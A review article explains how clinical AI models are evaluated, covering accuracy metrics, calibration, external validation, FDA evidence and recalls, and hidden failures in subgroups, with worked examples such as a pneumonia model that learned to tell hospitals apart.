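# Retrospective, prospective and interventional evidence for the reliability of clinical AI models

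## Clinical AI models and the three questions asked of them

A clinical AI model is a computer program that takes in information about a patient, such as a scan, blood results or a typed question, and returns a diagnosis, a probability, a warning or advice. Its developers fit the program to a large number of past examples instead of writing out the medical rules, so its output for a new patient depends on regularities in those examples. Some of these regularities come from disease, but others come from the way a particular hospital takes images, orders tests or keeps records. A model can therefore do well on its developers' data but worse in clinical use. Hospitals and regulators want evidence before they rely on a model, and different kinds of evidence support different claims about it.

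### Three families of model

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label or a score. One familiar use is screening for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye. A technician photographs the retina, and the model returns a score for disease. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, trained on 128,175 graded photographs. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), written at the US Food and Drug Administration, lists other products of this kind, which mark possible nodules on chest X-rays, move urgent scans up the queue or point out lesions during an endoscopy.

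A risk score uses data already in the health record to estimate the probability of an event. For example, surgeons use a calculator from the American College of Surgeons to estimate the chance of death or a complication from 21 facts known before an operation. Its developers built it using data from 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals. Early warning scores are also risk scores. They combine measurements such as pulse and blood pressure to alert staff that a patient on an ordinary ward is getting worse.

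Language models return text. A patient may describe a headache and ask whether it can wait until Monday, or a doctor may ask which antibiotic suits someone with failing kidneys. Some models also accept images, and some are used as scribes to draft consultation notes. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that one vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million encounters a week.

To assess whether any of these models is right, a study needs a reference standard, which is the diagnosis or outcome it treats as the truth. This is easy for the surgical calculator, because the hospital recorded whether each patient died. A retinal photograph has no comparable recorded outcome, so the developers of the retinopathy model checked it against the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists. A paragraph of advice has no single correct version, so clinicians have to judge each answer against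 the evidence, and they sometimes disagree. In an audit of 124 urology consultations that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts and reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The auditor's measured accuracy depended on whose judgement served as the reference standard.

A sound reference standard may also exist for only some of the relevant patients. In *AI as an intervention*, Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) give the example of models that detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap electrical tracing. The true diagnosis comes from an ultrasound scan of the heart, which doctors order for only some patients. A model's results in that group do not carry over directly to everyone who has an electrocardiogram, because the disease is not equally common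 in the two groups.

### Three questions and the studies that answer them

People ask how often a clinical AI model is right, what changes when people use it, and what its answer depends on.

To learn how often a model is right, researchers compare its output with the reference standard. In a retrospective study, they do this on stored cases whose outcomes they already know. In a prospective study, they run the model on new patients as they arrive and collect the outcomes afterwards. The model often runs in silent mode, meaning the people treating the patients do not see its output. To learn what changes when people use the model, researchers compare care with it to care without it. The cleanest comparison is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients or clinicians get the model. To learn what the model's output depends on, researchers use an input intervention, in which they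 alter one part of the input, hold the rest fixed and see whether the output changes.

A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes accuracy from effect using an older technology, the HIV test. Measuring the test's accuracy takes one study, and finding out whether testing donated blood reduces infections takes another. An early warning score might correctly flag patients whom the nurses were already watching, and so change nothing. A model might also help patients in a trial at one hospital while relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label there but is not a sign of the disease. It would then lose its value at a hospital where the cue is missing.

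### How often is the model right?

Most models produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as positive or raises an alert. Every patient then falls into one of four groups. For example, a hospital might run a model on 10,000 patients, 300 of whom have the disease, using a threshold that gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
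|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 240 | 970 | 1,210 |
| No alert | 60 | 8,730 | 8,790 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The standard measures are ratios taken from this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who are flagged: 240 / 300 = 80%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease who are not flagged: 8,730 / 9,700 = 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease: 240 / 1,210, or about 20%.

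Four alerts in five are false, although both of the first two figures look respectable. The cause is the number of healthy people. A false alarm rate of 10% among 9,700 patients yields far more alerts than a detection rate of 80% among 300. Written with prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, the relation is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

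The positive predictive value here is 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.097), or about 20%. This is the relevant number for the nurse who answers the alert. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the patient's true condition, which nobody knows when the alert sounds, whereas positive predictive value is conditional on the alert. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is even less useful. It is 89.7% in the example, but a program that never raised an alert would reach 97%.

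Papers on clinical models usually lead with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

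That definition explains why the AUROC does not reveal the figure of 20%. Each comparison takes one ill patient and one healthy patient, so the two groups always meet in equal numbers. In the example hospital there are 32 healthy patients for every ill one, and this ratio never enters the calculation. Suppose for simplicity that the model's only output is alert or no alert, and count ties as half. The AUROC is then the average of sensitivity and specificity, 0.85, and it stays at 0.85 however rare the disease becomes:

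| Patients with the disease, per 10,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2,400 | 700 | 77% | 0.85 |
| 300 | 240 | 970 | 20% | 0.85 |
| 30 | 24 | 997 | 2% | 0.85 |

Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC do not depend on prevalence, as Petrick and colleagues note, so a developer can add extra diseased cases to a test set without distorting them, provided that the added cases resemble the ones a clinic would see. Positive predictive value does depend on prevalence, so the value from such a test set does not apply to the clinic. *AETHER*, a 2026 paper on a smartphone video system that checks the blood supply of transplanted tissue, reports a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.89. The positive predictive value was 0.71 in the study group, where 24% of patients had a compromised blood supply, but it would be about 0.29 at a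 more realistic prevalence of 5%.

Choosing between models by AUROC can lead a hospital to the less practical one. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two illustrative early warning scores, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.88. At a threshold that detects 85% of deteriorating patients, the first has a positive predictive value of about 11% and produces 16 calls a day for every 100 patients. The second detects 70%, but its positive predictive value is 30% and it produces six calls a day, so a ward with few nurses might well prefer it.

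Romero-Brufau and colleagues conclude that the AUROC can mislead when the condition is rare. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, arguing that the AUROC is a clear measure of how well a model ranks patients, but that even a high value does not show that the model is useful. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because both groups want papers to report how models perform at thresholds that a clinic would use.

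### Probabilities and thresholds

Ranking patients correctly is also different from giving them correct probabilities. A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match the observed frequencies. In an example from *Artificial Intelligence Model Development and Validation* (Liu, Estiri and colleagues, 2022), if a well-calibrated model assigns a risk of 0.9 to each of 100 patients, about 90 of them should turn out to have the condition.

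Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. Its AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the women, so dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged. Even a woman at extreme risk would then appear not to need major surgery.

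Calibration matters because clinicians act when a predicted probability crosses a threshold. A common threshold for ADNEX is 10%, above which the surgeon performs the more extensive operation suited to cancer. Choosing 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. At that threshold ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer, and missed 20 cancers. A different decision needs a different threshold. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* argues that a test for ruling out a heart attack should miss very few cases, while clinicians screening for a rare heart muscle disease have to weigh each extra detection against scans, referrals and anxiety among healthy people.

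Net benefit accounts for this trade-off. It is the share of all patients who are true positives minus the share who are false positives, with the latter multiplied by t / (1 − t), where t is the threshold. At a 10% threshold, this weight is one ninth, and ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44. Giving every woman the extensive operation without using a model has a net benefit of about 0.43 on the same data, because nearly half of the women had cancer and a missed cancer counts nine times as heavily as an unnecessary extensive operation. So a model with an AUROC of 0.91 adds only a little at this threshold in this population. Net benefit is still calculated from recorded outcomes, and it assumes that clinicians follow the threshold and that the operation has the effect they expect.

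### What changes when people use it?

Once staff act on a model's predictions, patients' outcomes are no longer the ones its developers recorded. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and it reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours because they have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the new policy withholds it from the patients who would have benefited.

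For example, suppose half of the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones, and that with radiotherapy 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive for six months. The model's AUROC is then 0.60. If the centre stops treating the fast group and their survival drops to 20%, the AUROC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. Anyone monitoring only accuracy would record an improvement, even though patients in the fast group were dying sooner.

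Conversely, a good model's predictions can start to look wrong if it identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and their doctors then prevent the attacks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove both results for a simplified setting, with two groups of patients and a past policy of treating everybody or nobody. They also show that in this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed no outcomes. Real hospitals are more complicated, and the proofs do not establish how often such harm occurs. But they show that continued accuracy is not enough to infer that a model benefits patients. Showing benefit requires a comparison with the care patients would have received without the model.

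### Two meanings of "intervention"

The word "intervention" refers to different things in the trial literature and the literature on what models rely on. For Joshi and colleagues, the intervention is on the patient. A hospital introduces a model, decisions change, and researchers measure the effect on health. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a paper on models that outline structures in microscope slides, describes interventions on the image. Its experiments alter the background or the tissue and measure how far the output shifts, without involving any patient's care.

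Both uses of "intervention" share a definition. *Causal Models* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) defines intervening on something as setting its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves everything else to run as before. A coin flip that decides who takes the drug in a trial is an intervention because it overrides the usual influences on that choice, such as education and health insurance. Editing one entry in a model's input is also an intervention.

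The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(x) to show that x is imposed rather than just observed. If Y is the result of interest, E[Y | x] is its average over cases that happen to have x, and E[Y | do(x)] is its average when x is imposed on every case. The two can differ widely because cases that happen to have x usually differ from the rest in other ways.

Liu and colleagues give a deliberately simplified example. Heart attacks are more common among people with grey hair because older people are more likely to have both, and a model fitted to the records of a million people may learn this association. Dyeing these people's hair black, which is do(black hair) in the world, would prevent no heart attacks. But changing "grey" to "black" in the model's input, with the rest of the record untouched, would lower the predicted risk. An input intervention therefore gives information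 about the model, but does not by itself show which treatment would help.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a simple example to show the difference between observing an input's value and setting it. Two binary inputs always agree in the data, and each is 1 half of the time. The model copies the first input and ignores the second. Among cases where the second input happens to be 1, the output is always 1, so the second input looks decisive. But if the second input is set to 1 while the first varies as usual, the average output stays at one half. A different model that copied the second input would give the same output on every recorded case. Testing both models on a single edited case in which the inputs disagree would distinguish them, but no accuracy study on the original records could, however large.

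This kind of experiment is easier than a trial in one respect. Janzing and colleagues observe that a program's inputs cause its output by construction, so the researcher needs no theory of how age, hair and heart disease influence one another. Making a clean edit is difficult, however. The crudest method is to remove something altogether. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that when images were blacked out, models answering yes/no questions about them still gave their original answer 57% of the time. Unrelated yes/no answers would agree about half the time, so that figure alone is modest evidence that the answers don't depend on the image. The small drop in the models' average confidence, from 0.87 to 0.79, is more worrying.

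Changing a single property of an image, such as the patient's age, is harder because a radiograph has no age field to overwrite. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) used a second model, the generator, to produce 16 versions of each chest radiograph, covering two sexes and eight ages, with the rest of the patient held fixed as far as possible. They then biased a classifier for fluid around the lungs by raising its score for every female patient by a set amount. The ordinary test error, a penalty for confident mistakes, was 0.444 without the bias, 0.445 and 0.443 under the two smaller biases, and 0.502 under the largest. The average error over the edited radiographs rose at every step, from 0.594 to 0.724, 0.771 and 0.919. The edited radiographs revealed the two smaller biases, which a conventional accuracy study would have missed, provided the generator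 changed only age and sex. If making a patient look older also added a trace of fluid, a change in the classifier's output would be correct. For this reason, Ibrahim and colleagues recommend checking the generator and keeping external validation, the test on patients from elsewhere, alongside their method.

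## Accuracy studies on past data

Most published accuracy figures for clinical AI models come from retrospective studies. These are quick and cheap because a model can score thousands of stored cases in a day. The meaning of an accuracy figure depends on which cases the researchers tested and how they obtained them.

### Four designs

In the simplest design, researchers set aside a random part of one dataset, fit the model to the rest, and score it on the part they set aside. A good result shows that the model has not just memorised its training cases. But the test cases come from the same scanners, staff and patient population as the training cases, so a shortcut the model learned in training also works in the test.

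Splitting the data by time gives a somewhat harder test. Researchers might fit the model to patients from 2015 to 2020 and test it on patients from 2021, which shows whether it stays accurate when equipment, treatment guidelines and the mix of patients change. Few researchers do this. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review of 169 studies, found none with a distinct test on later patients, and 136 with no clearly identifiable independent test.

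External validation tests a model on data from another hospital, region or population. Success there is better evidence that the model has learned to detect signs of disease, and the evidence is stronger the more the new setting differs from the original. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review of 33 studies, found five that had tested their models on data from a held-back centre in the same research project that supplied the training data. The review did not count these tests as truly independent because all the centres shared the same protocols and quality control.

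One model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, shows the usual drop in performance outside internal testing. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* reports an AUROC of 0.88 in internal testing, 0.84 on patients from a later period and 0.82 on patients from another place.

In a reader study, doctors and the model judge the same cases, and researchers score both against the same reference standard. In a common variant, each doctor reads the cases once alone and once with the model's output. Comparing the model with doctors helps researchers interpret its score, since an AUROC of 0.85 means little without knowing how well doctors would do. Poorly chosen cases can still bias the comparison. If they come from the hospital that supplied the training data, the model has an advantage that it will lose elsewhere.

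Doctors may also be at a disadvantage in reader studies. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) point out in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* that a chest X-ray cannot establish pneumonia by itself, because the diagnosis also requires suggestive symptoms. In a reader study that shows only images, doctors lack information they would have at work. They also know that their answers will not affect a patient's care.

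### How a design inflates accuracy

A common error is to split a dataset at random by image rather than by patient. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) dataset contains 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, or about 3.6 per patient. If 70% of the images go into training, then for a test image from a patient with four images, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) that at least one of the other three is in the training set. The model can match the ribcage or pacemaker and repeat the diagnosis attached to it in training, which doesn't help with a new patient. Zech and colleagues avoided this by putting all of each patient's images in either the training set or the test set.

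Testing on clear-cut cases also raises a model's score. Suppose a model ranks an advanced cancer above a healthy person 98% of the time, and an early cancer above a healthy person 70% of the time. Its AUROC will be 0.98 in a study that compares only advanced cancers with healthy volunteers, but about 0.78 (0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.70) in a clinic where 70% of the cancers are early. The score will probably be lower still if the patients without cancer have benign lumps that resemble cancer. Zech and colleagues note that a model may even score higher on an external test set than on an internal one if a physician has picked out clear examples for the external set.

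Labels are another source of error. Most research groups can't pay doctors to re-examine 100,000 images, so they take labels from existing hospital records. Zech and colleagues used a program to extract labels from radiologists' reports for one of their three sources, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They checked it against 122 reports that people had labelled. The program marked 41 reports as positive for pneumonia, seven of them wrongly, and missed seven others that were positive.

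Label errors usually lower a model's measured score if they are random, but raise it if they follow a pattern the model can detect. The Mount Sinai program counted a report as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, whereas the other two sources used stricter rules. A model that recognises Mount Sinai images can therefore score higher by predicting the labelling rule. Billing codes carry a similar risk. Staff enter them to claim payment and can only enter conditions that somebody looked for, so a model may score well against the codes by predicting which patients doctors investigate.

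Some inputs exist only because a doctor already suspected the diagnosis. Many of the NIH X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show the chest drain that treats it. A model that detects drains will score well on these images and may miss untreated patients who have just arrived. In health records, a specialist referral or a rarely ordered blood test can reveal the doctor's suspicion. Researchers can set the time at which the prediction is due and delete everything recorded later, but a test ordered just before then still reflects that suspicion. Test sets for language models also contain questions about an image that a model can answer without the image.

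### A pneumonia model that could tell hospitals apart

In 2018, developers were reporting impressive results from AI models on chest X-rays, but Zech and colleagues knew of no study that had checked whether such models worked at other hospitals. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai and a hospital network in Indiana. Their best network, trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together, had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images. When the researchers set the threshold in each test so that the network detected at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it wrongly flagged 29% of the images without pneumonia from NIH and Mount Sinai, and 77% of those from Indiana.

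Even the figure of 0.931 was misleading. The same network scored 0.733 on NIH images alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone. It scored higher on the two sets combined because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at the NIH (1.2%).

The effect follows from the definition of AUROC, which is the probability that a program scores a random positive image above a random negative one. About 91% of the positive images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the negative ones came from the NIH. In a random pair, there is therefore a 73% chance that the positive image is from Mount Sinai and the negative one from the NIH. A program that simply scores Mount Sinai images higher than NIH images ranks such a pair correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and the program ranks them correctly half the time by chance. Its AUROC is therefore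 about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86, although it uses no information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program on their test images.

The researchers trained a neural network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right differed between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without them. In a sample of NIH images, nearly three quarters of the image regions were each enough to identify the source.

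To test whether pneumonia networks use such cues, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, but the share at each hospital varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, both training hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
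| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the imbalance grew in either direction, the network did better at the training hospitals and worse in Indiana. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original fall from 0.931 to 0.815, which could also reflect differences in age, illness or labelling.

The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the images there were positive. The 95% confidence interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained on images from a single hospital showed no significant loss in Indiana, although each did worse at the other training hospital than at its own. The images were also shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. Zech and colleagues suspected that this removed fine signs of disease and made the networks rely more on other cues, so newer models may not show a drop of the same size.

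### External validation in recent reviews

Recent reviews suggest that accuracy still tends to fall when researchers test models elsewhere, and that most studies don't include such tests. In the review of knee osteoarthritis, nine of the 33 studies (27%) included external validation. The median AUROC was 0.81 across 40 internally tested models and 0.75 across ten externally tested ones. The two groups contain different models, so the gap of 0.06 only roughly indicates how much a given model's AUROC would fall. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a 2025 review of models for intensive care, found that one third of studies included external validation. Where a study reported both internal and external results, the external AUROC was often lower by nearly 0.05 to 0.1.

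Other estimates of how often researchers test models on data from elsewhere differ because they count different things. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, searched nine leading medical informatics journals and found that only 3.7% of machine learning articles from 2010 to 2023 reported external validation. They searched for particular phrases in titles, abstracts and keywords, so they probably missed some studies. Of the 239 articles they found, 232 came from the last five years, which shows that the practice is becoming more common. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, examined 56 models that hospitals had put into use and found external validation for 27% of them.

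Algorithms vary widely around the average loss. In 2022, Yu and colleagues reviewed deep learning algorithms for radiology. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* that 46.5% of the algorithms changed little on external data, 24.4% lost at least 0.05 but less than 0.10 in AUROC, and another 24.4% lost 0.10 or more. A few improved. Results also vary within a single disease. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a 2026 review, includes a model based on brain-wave recordings whose accuracy rose from 99.7% to 99.9% at another centre, and a voice model whose AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78.

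This spread matters more than the average to a hospital considering a model. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, also from 2026, reports an average sensitivity of 0.92 in studies with only internal tests and 0.90 in studies with external ones. But the 95% prediction interval for the external studies, the range in which a new study's result would be expected to fall, runs from 0.32 to 0.99. At the next hospital, the model might therefore miss anywhere from almost none to about two thirds of the patients with lupus.

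Sensitivity and specificity can also change separately. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review of six studies, describes an image classifier that its developers tested on older trauma patients. Sensitivity barely changed, from 85% to 86%, but specificity fell from 94% to 70%, which means false alarms among patients without the condition rose from 6% to 30%. A model can still perform well overall at an external hospital while failing in a subgroup of its patients.

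### The dispute over external validation

If a result at one hospital is such a poor guide to the next, there is reason to question relying on it. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *All models are local* that external validation is insufficient and may not even be necessary. Researchers usually choose external datasets because the data are available, and a good result applies only to one population, place and period.

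Youssef and colleagues also argue that many models should not be expected to work everywhere. Some models use facts about how a hospital delivers care, which the researchers call operational inputs. Hospitals in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai have different patients, treatment protocols and ways of collecting data. The researchers would question how a model for predicting readmissions could work equally well in all three.

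Their alternative is recurring local validation. A hospital first tests the model on its own past records, or runs it in silent mode if it has none. It adjusts the model to local data, then repeats the test at regular intervals for as long as the model is in use. They accept that external validation builds confidence about a well-defined population. But they question whether a hospital with no data of its own could rely on a test from a similar population, because nobody has a validated measure of similarity and two hospitals with similar patients may have very different equipment and workflows.

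Part of the disagreement is about what "external validation" means. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) defends external validation as necessary in most cases, but defines it as a test on new data that represent the population in which the model will be used. Data from patients in later years can qualify. Under this definition, the local test that Youssef and colleagues want before deployment counts as external validation. The remaining disagreement is about the value of testing a model at hospitals other than the one that plans to use it.

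The best argument for testing a model on data from other hospitals is that a test at one hospital cannot reveal whether the model relies on clues specific to that hospital. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers. A network could tell the two departments' images apart without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% of images, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department). A pneumonia model could therefore use the type of machine as a clue and pass every local test until the hospital bought new machines. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference only when they looked through the images, and they therefore recommend testing on data from a varied collection of hospitals.

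Local validation also requires enough local cases with known diagnoses. *Generalization in medical AI* (2023) treats it as one of several levels of testing, suited to hospitals that have such data. The 39 positive cases in Indiana left a wide margin of error, and a small hospital may have no more than that. Once staff act on the model's output, treatment can also change the outcomes used in repeated checks, as van Amsterdam and colleagues showed. Testing in silent mode avoids this problem, but only before the model goes live.

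Youssef and colleagues cite the Epic sepsis model, a commercial warning system that performed much worse in later studies than its vendor had reported. The example supports local testing, and the vendor has since decided to adapt the model to each site. It also supports external validation, because tests by outside hospitals revealed the problem. A hospital about to switch on a model should give most weight to results from its own recent patients. Regulators and buyers have to decide before those results exist, and for them external tests are more informative than another random split of the developer's data. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a 2025 review, calls such tests invaluable but cautions that retrospective results show how stable a model's performance is across datasets, not necessarily that the model is usable in a clinic.

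### The evidence behind devices cleared in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not usually require a new trial before a company can sell an AI device. Most devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) reports 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list up to June 2026, covering about 1,195 distinct devices. The 510(k) process accounted for 96.2% of these authorisations.

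Li, He and colleagues (2026) provide the newest broad count of study designs in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. They used a language model to read the FDA's public summaries for 1,227 devices authorised up to July 2025. Only 54% of the summaries mentioned any clinical testing. The share describing a prospective study stayed at around 10% throughout the period, while the share describing tests at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%. These figures are approximate, since the language model's answers about clinical testing matched those of human readers in only 81% of the summaries the readers checked.

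A more detailed breakdown comes from Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, who examined 903 devices authorised up to August 2024:

| Clinical evidence in the FDA's public documents | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No clinical study | 218 | 24% |
| No statement either way | 180 | 20% |
| Clinical study of unstated design | 259 | 29% |
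| Retrospective study | 193 | 21% |
| Prospective study without randomisation | 41 | 5% |
| Randomised trial | 12 | 1% |

For 94% of the devices, the documents did not identify a prospective study. Many of the studies of unstated design were probably retrospective. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* sorts every device into one of three groups: 68.6% had a retrospective analysis, 22.8% had no clinical testing and 8.6% had a formal trial.

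Studies of patient outcomes are rarer still. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined devices authorised up to December 5, 2025, and could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial. They describe all 34 trials as prospective in their abstract but list four as retrospective in their breakdown. Three of the trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

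All these counts rely on public documents, which may omit evidence that the FDA has seen. The summaries that Li and colleagues analysed averaged 11 pages, whereas a full submission often runs to hundreds. But hospitals have to choose devices using what is public. According to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*, the FDA's own view is that retrospective tests help to establish a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing, real-world conditions.

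Recalls, in which a company corrects or withdraws a faulty product, offer some evidence on whether the missing studies matter. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty.

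A later analysis weakens this conclusion. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. But companies had also recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. After adjusting for hardware and other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% risk with one, with large uncertainty around both figures. Lee and colleagues had not adjusted for hardware, so part of the difference they found may reflect the kind of product.

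Among the recalled devices that Lee and colleagues examined, those with retrospective validation averaged 1.9 recalls each, those with prospective validation averaged 2.0, and those with no reported validation averaged 3.4. These figures do not show that prospective studies prevent more faults than retrospective ones.

### Reporting standards

Researchers have written guidelines to make flaws in accuracy studies easier to spot. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for papers on prediction models. It covers how researchers used their data for training and testing, and how they handled differences in performance between hospitals. A paper would not meet the checklist if it reported only the pneumonia network's pooled AUROC of 0.931 and left out the 0.733 and 0.805 at the individual hospitals.

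STARD-AI is a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy. Authors who follow it describe how they selected patients, how severe the disease was, and what other conditions the patients without it had. These details would reveal whether a study had compared patients with advanced cancer to healthy volunteers. Reviewers use PROBAST+AI to judge a study's risk of bias. Among other things, they check whether every input would be available when the model is due to make its prediction, which would catch a model that relied on a chest drain or a late blood test.

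Such tools identify weak studies but do not correct their results. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a review, used PROBAST+AI and rated 64 studies at high risk of bias in model development and 50 in model evaluation. Its pooled AUROC for 18 externally validated studies was 0.794. About 96% of the variation in their results came from differences between the studies rather than chance, so a hospital could not expect a figure close to 0.794 from its own patients.

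## How failures hide beneath a good average

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients who have a disease. The common form affects 950 of them, and the model catches 96% of these cases. The other 50 have a rare form, and the model catches 40% of these.

| | Patients | Caught | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common form | 950 | 912 | 38 | 96% |
| Rare form | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
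| All patients | 1,000 | 932 | 68 | 93.2% |

The model misses 30 of the 50 patients with the rare form but still has a high overall sensitivity of 93.2%, because these patients are too few to change the overall figure much. It would be 91.2% if the model missed all 50 and 96.2% if it caught them all.

A model can perform poorly on a subgroup that nobody labelled or reported, so the overall score hides the failure. Researchers call this hidden stratification. The failure is harder to notice when the subgroup is small or when easy cases raise the overall score. A model can also have a good AUROC but use a threshold that misses most patients with the condition. The usual measures count every missed patient equally, even when some misses are far more dangerous.

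### Chest drains and other subgroups in X-rays

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, looked for such failures in three sets of X-rays. They used finer labels from a radiologist to recalculate each model's performance by subgroup.

A model for detecting hip fractures at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia had an AUROC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of 643 fractures. But it caught only 91.1% of the 81 fractures through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of the 38 fractures that were hard to see. These percentages imply that it missed about 12 fractures, and that about seven of those were in the neck of the thigh bone, though such fractures made up only 13% of the cases.

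The study's best-known example concerns collapsed lungs and the chest drains that treat them. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain.

| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
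| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.87 | not reported |

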